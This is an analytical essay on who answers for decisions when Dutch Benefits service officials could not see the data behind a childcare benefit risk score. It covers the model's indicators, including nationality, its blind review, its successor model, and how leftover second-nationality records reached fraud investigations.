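# Who answers for a flagged citizen when officials cannot see the data behind a risk score

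## Scores, flags and what it means to answer for a decision

Many public authorities use software to choose which applications or citizens to check more closely. The software compares each case with earlier ones and gives it a risk score, a number that ranks it by its estimated chance of error or fraud. Officials then check the cases that rank highest. Welfare agencies, police forces and immigration services work this way, and Amnesty International, in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), wants states to ban the practice in all three fields. One of its objections is that people are singled out for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they have done themselves.

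In most such systems an official still makes the final decision. But that official may be unable to see the data behind the score, and the people who supplied the data, built the model and run the agency each know only part of how the decision was reached. This makes it hard to say who can explain the decision to the citizen it affects, and who has to answer for it if it was wrong.

### One application and the people who handle it

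In this invented example, a parent in the Netherlands asks in 2016 for a higher childcare benefit because her son will spend more hours in day care. Her request follows a real route, which the Dutch state secretary for finance described in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

The request arrives at the Benefits service (Toeslagen), which pays childcare and rent benefits and was then part of the tax administration. A computer system recalculates the benefit and prepares a draft decision. Once a month, before any money goes out, a separate risk model processes all the draft decisions. It uses the parent's income, family situation and childcare costs from the draft, and the service adds other facts, such as how many people have registered at her address. Each register or earlier file that supplies such a fact is a data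 source. One was the national childcare register, described in an annex to the letter, *Bron data Landelijk Register Kinderopvang* (Eerste Kamer, 2021). Clerks who keep such a register can affect a score without handling benefit claims.

The service's employees and data specialists built the model in 2013. They chose the indicators, the data items that can raise or lower a score, and fed the model thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The service's management team owned the system in practice because it could stop the model, and it did so permanently in July 2020.

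The parent's draft decision now gets a score between 0 and 1. Flagging is a separate step, in which a person or application is selected for extra checks. The service flagged only as many of the highest-scoring drafts as its staff had time to examine. It also kept some files out of manual review whatever their score, for instance when the applicant had an objection pending. In a follow-up letter in the Tweede Kamer papers, the state secretary wrote that you can tell little about the chance of selection from an individual score, because that chance depends on how everybody else scores. A parent who was not selected one month could therefore be selected the next with the same score, and have to wait for her money.

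If the service flags the parent, her file goes to a reviewer, the official who decides the case or prepares the decision. The reviewer checks the application against the legal requirements and asks her for documents if something looks wrong. The parent keeps her old benefit but does not get the increase until the reviewer finishes. The head of the service and the state secretary rank above the reviewer. The state secretary had to explain the model to parliament in November 2021, two years after the service last used it.

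The reviewers at the Benefits service knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This blind review prevents reviewers from deferring to the score, but it also prevents them from telling the parent why the service picked her. The state secretary presented the arrangement as an ordinary check against the law. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) treats it as a lack of accountability. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, connects it to the trouble people had in finding out what mistake they had made. The state secretary and the two organisations agree on what the reviewer could see, but disagree about whether a correct check of the file is enough when nobody can account for the choice of file.

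### What accountability requires

Politicians often use "accountable" to praise any authority that behaves openly and fairly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a companion paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls the broad meaning a virtue and the narrow one a mechanism.

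The narrow definition excludes much of what is called accountability. An agency that publishes its model has become more transparent, but no forum has questioned it yet. A ministry that consults welfare recipients before buying software has let them participate, but it has not given an account, because an account concerns past conduct.

Scholars disagree about the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens insists on it because without it the actor merely volunteers information. The consequences need not be formal sanctions. A minister may have to resign, an official's reputation may suffer, and an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still obtain redress because parliament can put pressure on the minister.

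Forums differ in what they ask. Courts test whether a decision was legal, parliaments whether the policy was defensible, and auditors and regulators whether the agency followed the rules they oversee. The citizen can also be a forum, but a weak one. Bovens doubts that clients and interest groups always qualify, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. The flagged parent can ask the Benefits service for reasons, but she usually needs a court, an ombudsman or a member of parliament to make the answer matter.

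### Many hands

Even a strong forum has to know which officials to call. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson adds in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that officials in this position are also less likely to notice their own share in the harm. The problem gets worse over time because people leave before their ideas take effect, so an organisation's conduct comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A data specialist who picked an indicator in 2013 may have left long before it counted against a parent in 2016.

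The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, the combined actions of several people lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, if a clerk records a wrong address and a reviewer loses a receipt, a patient investigator could trace each error to the person who made it. A void is harder to deal with because investigators can reconstruct every step and still find no one responsible.

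Scoring software increases the number of people involved in a decision. *Bureaucratic Silences*, a 2026 study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that public-sector algorithms tend to shift discretion among frontline staff, technical systems and managers rather than remove it. When an authority buys its software, private companies become involved too. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, argues that such partnerships spread decisions across so many organisations that a forum may find no one it can meaningfully hold to account.

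Bovens lists four ways a forum can decide who answers for an organisation's conduct. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, call the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Courts tend to use the first and parliaments the second. Calling the person at the top is quick, but Thompson observes that leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer little for it, and that the search for others responsible often stops there.

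Liability, a legal duty to pay or repair, is different from accountability. An agency can be liable even when nobody there can reconstruct what happened, and liability does not depend on anyone's guilt. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that a state can fine an organisation whether or not philosophers consider it a moral agent. Liability also has legal limits. Bovens noted in 2007 that Dutch law accepted criminal liability for local public bodies but not for the organs of the state.

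Moral blame applies to persons and has stricter conditions. Thompson holds that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. A reviewer in a blind review can fairly plead ignorance of the score, but the manager who arranged the review that way has a much weaker excuse. A minister may have to account to parliament for a model that predecessors approved, yet deserve no blame for it.

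### Three ways the data disappear from view

Officials can lose sight of the data behind a score for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

In the simplest case, the authority holds the score and the data behind it, but somebody has decided that the reviewer's screen will not show them. The reviewers at the Benefits service were in this position. An authority can change this without anyone else's permission.

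In other cases the supplier, the company that builds, sells or runs the software, keeps the method secret. Madalina Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and whose maker has not released the source code. American freedom of information law also lets the federal government refuse requests about outside software on trade secrecy grounds. The authority using the score may not know how it is calculated, and cannot explain it to anyone else. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) likewise finds that heavy reliance on private vendors widens the information gap and limits independent audits. Getting the method disclosed requires a better contract, a court order or a change in the law.

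Finally, officials may miss data that no one is hiding, because it is scattered across systems that nobody searches together. When parliament demanded all documents about the Dutch model, the state secretary sent more than seventy but could not promise that the set was complete, because most were working papers that staff had never put in the central archives, according to the Tweede Kamer letter. Facts about an individual parent can likewise be scattered across registers, old files and correspondence, and a reviewer with permission to see them all may still not know where to look.

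### The explanation gap and the consequence gap

A flagged citizen can face two separate failures. One is an explanation gap, where nobody can tell her, or a forum acting for her, why the authority decided as it did. The other is a consequence gap, where the decision was wrong and nobody bears the consequences.

Showing people the data is not enough to explain a score, because a score usually reflects a combination of indicators. In a later analysis of the Dutch model, published in the Tweede Kamer papers, officials found that citizens did not reach the highest risk group on one indicator alone, so no single item would have answered the parent's question. Some models are far more complicated. Busuioc notes that COMPAS uses 137 features, although researchers have matched its performance with models that use two or three. At least in this case, an authority could have chosen a simpler model.

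An explanation also has to suit the forum. Smith objects to relying on individual explanations because the reasons for one refusal may satisfy the person refused and still conceal a bias that is visible only across thousands of files. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem when it compared the Canadian government's published assessment of its visa triage system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The assessment described safeguards and impacts but did not give applicants usable access to the logic of decisions, so they tried to piece it together from one another's results. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, but the study shows that a government can disclose a great deal about a system and still leave the people subject to it guessing.

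Busuioc explains how the first gap contributes to the second. Building on Bovens, she divides accountability into phases of information, explanation and consequences, each of which depends on the one before. If the supplier withholds the method or the model is too complex to follow, the forum lacks the information it needs to test the reasoning behind a decision. A citizen who does not know the reasoning cannot show that it fails in her case, so she has little chance of redress, and the agency misses the complaint that might have alerted it to a faulty model. The official who was supposed to catch errors is no better placed, and Busuioc warns that human review can become "a hollow check" under these conditions.

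Her main example is a criminal case from Wisconsin. A trial judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a man to six years in prison, although the company that produced the score had not disclosed its method to the court or the defendant. The state's supreme court held that this did not violate his right to due process. The man had found a forum with real power, but neither he nor the judges could examine how the program had assessed him.

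Busuioc's argument is conceptual, and she supports it with examples rather than counts of how many challenges fail for lack of an explanation. Her material also includes a partial exception. Journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, found a pattern of racial disparity in COMPAS without seeing the code, by comparing its predictions with what defendants later did. The company behind COMPAS disputed their standard of fairness. Outsiders who can get a secret model's results can therefore sometimes use them to question the model, but such a comparison tells an individual defendant little about his own score.

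A good explanation also does not guarantee consequences. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its 567-page report described what the American government had failed to do, but the commission chose not to assign individual blame. It wrote that "information was not shared", without naming the officials who should have shared it. Thompson complains that a reader who wanted to prevent the next failure could not tell which offices to redesign.

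## The Dutch childcare benefit model and what its reviewers could see

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Benefits service used a program it called the risk classification model to score requests for childcare benefit and rent benefit only. The state secretary told the Tweede Kamer on 26 November 2021 that the ordinary payment system could check the other benefits well enough without such a model.

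Two further official documents show how the model worked. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), draws on eight scorecards and on staff answers to investigators' questions. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, a privacy impact assessment, lists the indicators, the data sources and the number of staff who had access.

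The service adopted that assessment only in March 2021, almost eight years after it began using the model. It had stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It had abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because nobody had properly described its privacy risks, which European data protection law required.

### From draft decision to delayed payment

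Before each monthly run, the service added to the draft decisions any other data the indicators needed. One indicator was the distance in kilometres between the parent's home and the childcare provider. The service took the provider's address from the national childcare register.

The model scored each draft with a scorecard that assigned points for a few dozen indicators. Some indicator values lowered the score. The better an indicator had separated correct from incorrect applications in the past, the more it counted. In the state secretary's example, past applications contained more errors when the provider was far away, so the model might raise the score when the distance exceeded 10 kilometres. The parent's own contribution, the part of the childcare bill she pays herself, often counted heavily because officials had found more errors where it was small.

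On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.05. More than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2, and a small group scored far higher.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recorded two rules for choosing which of these high-scoring applications went to a reviewer. Staff told its investigators that reviewers received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The service said in a written answer that reviewers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring ones below 0.8. Both accounts can be true if fewer than 100 applications scored above 0.8 in a typical month. The state secretary gave neither number and mentioned only the limit set by the available staff.

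The parent in the example kept her old benefit while she waited for her increase. A new applicant received nothing until the reviewer finished, which took one month and sometimes several. The state secretary acknowledged that this could get people into financial difficulty. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of benefit payments. That fits the new applicants, but by the state secretary's account it overstates what happened to parents who were already receiving the benefit.

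### How the model "learned"

The service's staff first tested which indicators predicted the verdicts in files that officials had already judged, and dropped the rest. Later they added new examples, mostly files that the model had selected and reviewers had then judged. Each round of training changed the weights, and an indicator that no longer predicted anything disappeared from the scorecard.

Amnesty International calls the model a self-learning algorithm that changed "independently and autonomously", and wants governments to ban such algorithms from decisions that affect people's rights. It fears that eventually nobody, including the designers, will understand how a decision was made. The Ministerie van Financiën, however, classed the model among regression models, a standard statistical technique, and noted that such models need frequent retraining with recent files, which did not always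 happen. The eight scorecards that investigators obtained date from four months in 2016, one in 2017, two in 2018 and one in 2019. Between training rounds the model applied a fixed table, which an analyst could open and read. The ministry admitted that staff could not always explain the score for each indicator. Amnesty's complaint applies more strongly to the people who handled the files, because they could not see the table at all.

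The training examples were a more serious weakness than the technique. If officials check mainly the people to whom a model already gives high risk scores, they will find errors mainly among those people, and retraining on the results will reinforce the scores. The ministry listed this risk in its assessment, noting that staff investigated only high scores and had no capacity to look for errors among low ones. The state secretary, however, wrote that officials had also judged randomly selected applications over the years. In 2021 the ministry proposed regular random sampling as a remedy, including among low scores, which suggests that earlier samples had not been enough.

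The verdicts could also be wrong. When a parent did not send the documents a reviewer asked for, or the service failed to record them properly, the service corrected her benefit even though she was entitled to it. Handled files became training examples, so the model could have learned from such a file as an example of an incorrect application, even when the only mistake was the service's.

The service could have noticed some of this by checking who had the highest scores. It evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of files and the money that the checks brought in, but according to the state secretary it did not think enough about the model's purpose or overall results. Staff began to look at this in 2018, but they did not describe the applicants with the 1,000 highest childcare scores until the end of 2019, when an advisory committee asked questions. These applicants were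 disproportionately city residents, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and households with an income below €20,000. They also tended to have several children in childcare, for long hours and far from home.

The state secretary attributed part of this pattern to the benefit system, which pays the most to people with low incomes, but she could not rule out that the model was biased.

### The Dutch citizenship indicator

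One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, so a British applicant and a Turkish applicant counted the same. Not having Dutch citizenship raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. According to the director of the Benefits service, it could not produce a high score by itself.

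The service had two reasons for including the nationality indicator. First, around the time staff built the model, a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Second, in the staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality found the application harder and made more mistakes. Those applicants needed help with the form, but the indicator made the service more likely to delay their money.

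Nationality is relevant to childcare benefit because a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no scorecard indicator that tested for lawful residence. The model therefore raised a non-Dutch parent's risk score without checking whether she met this condition. The authority concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

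The government disputed part of this in its correspondence with Amnesty International. It argued that asking about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since the question divides applicants only by nationality. The government also pointed out that the data protection authority had not found officials stopping benefits because of nationality after a file was selected. Amnesty replied that the selection itself was discriminatory. That reply is persuasive, because the delay in payment began with selection, however fairly the reviewer then behaved.

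Official accounts differ on when the model began using the indicator. The state secretary wrote that it was part of the model from the start in 2013, and the tax administration told investigators the same. The data protection authority dated its use only from March 2016, because the service had not documented earlier training rounds and the authority would not accept an undocumented statement as proof.

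The end dates differ because the service used the indicator for two benefits. The service removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors, but kept it in the rent model until after April 2019. The authority had investigated only childcare benefit, so its account ends in October 2018. The service therefore most likely used the indicator for childcare benefit from 2013 to October 2018, and scorecards prove its use in the second half of that period.

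The tax administration said the indicator had lost predictive value because public information and the application form had improved. The state secretary added that help in other languages may have contributed. If they were right, the service reduced errors by helping people apply, which it could have done without scoring anyone's nationality.

Outside bodies struggled to establish even that the indicator existed. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after an explanation from the service, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. In July 2017 the tax administration nevertheless told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks. The director of the Benefits service admitted in April 2019 that this answer was not entirely complete.

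The scorecard was also hard to interpret. The authority reproduced the nationality line from May 2018, which gave 8 points for code 1 and minus 1 point for code 0, but printed no key. In the ministry's list of indicators, 1 means Dutch and 0 means not Dutch. If points had raised the risk, Dutch applicants would have been rated as riskier, which contradicts every statement by the service. Points therefore probably counted in the applicant's favour, as they do in a credit score, but a parent who obtained the card could easily have read it backwards.

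The service remained interested in where people came from after the indicator was removed. The Ministerie van Financiën still listed the age of the applicant's citizen service number among the childcare indicators in its assessment. Staff used it to estimate how long somebody had been in the country. The ministry planned to delete it in 2021. The state secretary warned that some indicators in these lists were never used, so its listing does not prove that it affected anybody's score.

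### What reviewers saw

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that reviewers could not see which indicators had produced a score. Its finding does not establish whether they could see the score itself, but the state secretary wrote in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that they did not know the score.

The way the service passed on the files partly explains this. Analysts drew up the list of selected applications, and other staff loaded it into the payment system in bundles for the reviewers. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the model's output files contained citizen service numbers and no other personal data. A reviewer could use the number to open the application, but could not tell from it what might be wrong with the application.

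Reviewers saw the application and everything the parent had entered. They could compare it with information from other organisations and ask the childcare provider for more. They could also telephone the parent, write to her for documents or invite her to a service desk. The payment system showed them her nationality, which they needed to judge whether she was living in the country lawfully, but they could not see that it had raised her score.

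On 17 November 2020, a year after the model last ran, only 13 employees had access to its data: nine analysts and four people who managed or developed the data system. The service did not control this access well. No defined team had exclusive permission to work on the model, and the ministry found that staff could have changed or exported data without proper authorisation because some logging was missing.

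Parents knew the least about the model. In a privacy statement on its website, the tax administration said it used "personal aspects" to select files and that a human always made the decision. The ministry itself described this information as indirect and limited. Amnesty found that parents did not know an algorithm had selected them, and received neither their scores nor a general list of risk factors. Parents could ask for access to their data, but the ministry limited that right because it believed disclosing the model would make effective checks impossible.

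### One wrong distance

The following scorecard is invented, but all its indicators resemble real ones. It is for the parent who asked for more hours of childcare in 2016. She is Dutch, single and poor, and her son goes to a centre 2 kilometres from her home. The centre moved there from another town, but the childcare register still lists the old address, 38 kilometres from her home. To keep the arithmetic simple, the risk score is the sum of the points.

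| Indicator | Parent's situation | Points with the correct distance | Points with the wrong distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Starting value | Same for everyone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Income | Below €20,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Partner | None | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Own contribution | Small | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Hours of care | Many | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Children in care | One | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Dutch citizen | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 |
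| Distance to provider | 2 km or 38 km | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| **Risk score** | | **0.65** | **0.87** |

The wrong distance raises her score from 0.65 to 0.87, so the service holds back her increase. A reviewer would see a file scored 0.65 only if there was time left for scores below 0.8. Being poor and single had already raised her score enough for the mistake to push it past 0.8. The same mistake would not have delayed a wealthier couple's money.

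The analyst, the reviewer and the parent each know something that the others do not.

| | Analyst | Reviewer | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is 0.87 | Can look it up | Does not know | Does not know |
| Distance raised the score | Can look it up | Does not know | Does not know |
| The recorded distance is 38 km | Can look it up, but has no reason to doubt it | Has no reason to check | Does not know |
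| The centre is 2 km away | Does not know | Can read it in the childcare contract | Knows |
| Which documents the service wants | Does not know | Knows | Finds out if the reviewer asks |

To correct the error, somebody would have to compare 38 kilometres with 2, and nobody has a reason to do so. The parent cannot find the mistake in her online benefits account if it shows only the data used to calculate her benefit, because distance is not part of that calculation. The reviewer finds her application correct and releases the increase with the arrears. In the next training round, her file counts as a correct application with a long distance, which may slightly weaken that indicator for everybody. Her record is still wrong and will count against her again the next time she reports a change.

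The Ministerie van Financiën had recognised in its assessment that wrong or outdated data could give somebody an undeserved high score. It rated the likelihood at 1 out of 5 and the impact at 4, and relied on agreements with the organisations that supplied the data. For data from outside the population register, which would include the childcare register, it judged the remaining risk very low and accepted it.

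### For and against blind review

The state secretary did not explain why the service kept the score from its reviewers, but there is a good argument for withholding it. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.87 may expect an error and treat an unclear receipt as a false one. Without the score, the reviewer has to find any error in the file itself. This helps the parent in the example, because her application was correct despite her wrong score.

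Blind review also protects the training data, because the model learned from reviewers' verdicts which applications were incorrect. If reviewers had known the scores and leaned towards them, high scores would have produced more findings of error, and training on those findings would have produced more high scores. Hiding the scores at least kept the verdicts independent of the model's predictions.

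The protection was incomplete, however. Reviewers could infer that a file had reached them for a reason, and that alone may have made them suspicious. They could also see the applicant's nationality. Even an impartial reviewer could do nothing about an unfair selection, because the service was already withholding the money when the file arrived.

The main objection is that a reviewer who does not know why a parent was flagged cannot tell her what to correct. If she telephones to ask what is wrong, the reviewer can tell her about a missing contract or payslip, but not about the distance. If nothing is missing, the reviewer has no answer. Amnesty International argues that parents who lacked this information could not defend themselves or challenge the model as discriminatory. The claim about challenging the model is stronger, because a parent could still object to the reviewer's decision and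 prove that she was entitled to the benefit, but she could hardly contest an indicator that nobody had told her about.

Blind review also undermined one of the ministry's safeguards. In its privacy assessment, the ministry presented human intervention as a way to detect and repair any unjustified distinction the model might make. Reviewers could not do this because they could not see which distinctions the model had made. They could prevent a wrong decision on the benefit, but they had no way to notice that the service kept selecting foreign parents or parents with a wrong address.

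The ministry defended secrecy by arguing that people could evade checks if they knew how the model worked. That is a reason to withhold the model's weights and thresholds, but a poor reason to withhold facts about a parent from her. If an official tells her that the register puts her childcare centre 38 kilometres away, she can correct the record if it is wrong, and she learns nothing that would help her cheat.

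The service could have combined most of the advantages of both approaches. A reviewer could first judge the file without the score and record the verdict, then open the indicators and go through them with the parent. The score would come too late to influence the verdict, and they would find the wrong distance. The fear of prejudging a file justifies hiding the reason only until the reviewer has decided.

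### The successor model

In 2020 the service's management concluded that the old model was not suited to treating people according to their circumstances, and staff began work on a different one, the "treatment choice model" (behandelkeuzemodel). They wrote down signs that experienced officials considered odd, rather than reusing the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. One such sign was a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean that the tenant does not know what amount to enter. The signs had no weights, and any one of them was enough to make an application eligible for review.

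The reviewer would know why the service had selected the application and would tell the applicant. The state secretary presented this as a form of service, in which reviewers would deal with the possible mistake directly and start within a month. The simpler design makes this possible because a reviewer can tell a tenant over the telephone, "You have changed your rent three times," and the tenant can answer. A total built from dozens of weighted indicators is much harder to explain in a sentence.

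This approach gives up the protection of blind review, because the reviewer starts with a suspicion. A specific question about the rent is probably less prejudicial than a high score, since the reviewer learns where to look but not how likely the applicant is to be wrong. The lower threshold is also a drawback, because one unusual but innocent fact can now be enough for a check.

Progress was slow. The service approved a pilot with 500 rent benefit applications in September 2021, and a letter to the Tweede Kamer in February 2022 still called the model a pilot. In the meantime the service drew up general rules for such tools. Dienst Toeslagen's *Kader met waarborgen voor selectie-instrumenten* (2023) includes the questions of whether the data suit a selection tool's purpose and whether the service may use them for it. Staff later renamed the model IGB-huur, short for "indication-based treatment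 for rent benefit", and ran a second pilot. In May 2025 the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that the pilot was over and that the service would start using the model on 1 June, almost five years after it abandoned the old one. IGB-huur covers only rent benefit, so it does not help parents with questions about childcare benefit.

### What the model did not cause

The model selected which parents the service would check before paying them. The recovery rules that ruined many families were separate from the model. Under its strict reading of the law, the service could reclaim the entire benefit if a childcare contract lacked a signature, or if a parent paid her own contribution late or incompletely. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €200 of her contribution unpaid could have to repay the whole €10,000. Some parents then also received an intent label, which barred them from repaying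 in instalments.

The model was used only on provisional payments, and the service intended it to prevent large debts by catching mistakes early. The state secretary acknowledged that checks often had the opposite effect, because a small error could have large consequences for the right to benefit. A fairer model would have subjected different parents to the same recovery rules. Under proportionate rules, a wrongly selected parent would usually have faced a delay and some paperwork.

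A rough calculation also suggests that the model cannot account for most of the harm. If reviewers received 100 childcare applications a month throughout the period, the model selected about 8,000 in total. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if each selected application came from a different family and all those families were harmed, they would equal less than a fifth of that number. The number of selections may have been higher or lower, because capacity varied and the rule about scores above 0.8 could have sent reviewers more than 100 applications in a month.

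Amnesty called the model a small but important part of the scandal and wrote that it did not trace all the harm to discrimination. It argued that selection exposed parents to everything that could follow, including harsh rules, unfounded accusations of fraud and ruthless recovery. The state secretary saw a resemblance between the people at the top of the model's list and the parents who later sought redress. The resemblance alone does not show that the model caused their problems, because low-income families with high benefits also had the most to lose under the recovery rules.

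Many other parents came under suspicion through investigations of groups. A joint team within the tax administration, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, looked for people who organised benefit fraud and often focused on childcare providers. Its investigations began with a tip from the police, a municipal health service or another department, for example about a childminder whose recorded hours did not add up. The team then collected data on the parents connected to the case. The tax administration told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it never used the model to choose these cases, but that the team occasionally requested the parents' risk scores to see whether many of them were high. The service had calculated these scores to plan its monthly checks, but they could also strengthen a suspicion of organised fraud. Until October 2018, the scores partly reflected whether the parents were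 Dutch.

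## Dutch nationality records and fraud labels that spread between systems

The Combiteam could look up risk scores, and it also requested the nationality of parents connected to a case, including any second nationality held by Dutch citizens. The Benefits service did not need those second nationalities to decide on benefits, and the population register stopped recording them in January 2014. After that, the team read copies left over from an older register.

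A correction or deletion at the source may never reach such copies, and the people who read them may not know where a fact came from or why somebody recorded it. The tax administration had the same problem with suspicions of fraud, which stayed on file after officials had investigated them.

### How second nationalities stayed in the benefits system

The Dutch population register holds basic facts about every resident, such as name, address, marital status and nationality. Public bodies must use it when they need those facts for their work. Until 6 January 2014 the register was called the GBA, and it listed both nationalities of a Dutch citizen who had two. Its successor, the BRP, lists only the Dutch one, but it still records all the nationalities of people who are not Dutch.

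In its July 2020 report on childcare benefit, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens traced how these facts reached the Benefits service. Every night the tax administration receives changes to the population register and stores them in the database Beheer van Relaties (BVR, "management of relations"), which also links people to their spouses, their children and the companies they own or run. BVR passes the changes to the Toeslagen Verstrekkingen Systeem (TVS), the payment system in which reviewers handle applications. In late 2010, staff first filled TVS with records of everybody living in the Netherlands and Dutch citizens abroad, including people who had never applied for a benefit. Since then TVS has processed only changes.

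The tax administration deleted the old second nationalities from BVR in early 2015, but they stayed in TVS, probably because of its design. TVS updated a person's record only when it received a change, and apparently nobody sent the removal of a second nationality as a change.

In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it had no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants. An official who searched only BVR would have found none, which may explain the wrong answer. The authority discovered the mistake after requesting papers about risk profiles that the tax administration had sent to the national ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry in February 2018. In them the tax administration acknowledged that TVS still held the second nationalities. When investigators visited its Utrecht office on 25 April 2019, they saw the record of a person listed as both Dutch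 and Turkish.

On 25 May 2018, when the current European data protection law took effect, TVS recorded two nationalities for 1.4 million people. On 12 January 2020 it still recorded two for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom only 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. A deletion round on 9 February left about 22,000. Most of these people had become Dutch after staff first loaded data into TVS, so the system had kept their old nationality alongside the new one. About 370 remained on 10 April. In July 2020 the tax administration reported that it had removed all the historical records, although TVS could still temporarily show two nationalities for someone becoming a Dutch citizen.

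The work took so long partly because the data were in several places.

| Place | When Dutch citizens' second nationalities disappeared |
|---|---|
| Population register | January 2014, when the BRP replaced the GBA |
| BVR | Early 2015 |
| TVS, two of the three subsystems with nationality data | September 2019 |
| TVS, the subsystem that sets benefit amounts | In stages, until July 2020 |
| Data warehouse and analysis environment | 2019 |
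| Archive copy of 12 September 2019 | Kept in a data vault for official investigators |

Ordinary reviewers could look up the second nationalities until mid-July 2019, after which only specialists with access to the database could. A Dutch applicant cannot lose the right to benefit because of a second nationality, so the authority judged that the service had kept this data unlawfully since January 2014.

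### Nationality in fraud investigations

Fraud investigators used second nationalities, although the risk model did not. They collected their data on parents by querying BVR and TVS, which produced a spreadsheet with columns headed "Nationality 1" and "Nationality 2". The numbers did not indicate which nationality came first or mattered more, and the first column could be empty while the second was filled. In a request that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduced, staff asked for dozens of details about each parent but not for the date or source of either nationality.

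From 2014, staff summarised the spreadsheets in an internal document called a quick-scan, which included a table of the nationalities in the group. They believed that a shared nationality, like family ties or a shared neighbourhood, could point to organised fraud.

The standard query template included nationality, so investigators received it without having to ask. All 213 queries that staff ran between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 returned it. An employee had doubted its usefulness in early 2018 and reported that April that it would no longer go into the quick-scans, but the queries kept returning it until staff changed the template ten months later.

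In two cases from 2014, the Benefits service searched for everyone of one nationality. One case, called Arena, began with 120 to 150 tax returns containing false deductions for gifts, all filed from a single internet address. Officials linked the address to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam and suspected that the person filing the returns was exploiting Ghanaians. The service then retrieved data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit.

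The quick-scan found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and suggested location as a likelier explanation. The tax administration no longer had the papers on the original tip, and the data protection authority could not work out why a suspicion about 150 people had led to a search of a whole nationality. The tax administration later called the search disproportionate. It said no further investigation of Ghanaian applicants had followed, but the authority could not confirm this.

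The other case, Beilen, started when two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again. The service retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. It considered 246 of them risky and decided to send them a "desk letter" (baliebrief). The authority found all these uses of nationality discriminatory and judged the two searches for a single nationality most severely.

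In July 2013 the service ordered a monthly overview of applications by nationality, to detect sudden increases. The employee responsible later deleted the queries, citing privacy rules, and only one result survived, in a colleague's own files. The authority therefore could not tell whether the overviews had really been monthly or when they had stopped. Deleting such files protects people from further use of their data, but it also destroys evidence of what officials did. The data vault was a better solution because it preserved the evidence and let only investigators see it.

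The service did not have complete information either. In June 2020, weeks before the authority published its report, the tax administration disclosed another query that included nationality. Staff ran it every week on new applications sent from internet addresses in certain countries. The authority left this query out of its report to avoid delaying publication.

### The fraud register FSV

From 4 November 2013 to 27 February 2020, the tax administration kept a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"). According to a letter in the Tweede Kamer papers, staff used it to record risk signals and requests for information. FSV stored these requests alongside suspicions, although a request for information about somebody is not evidence of fraud.

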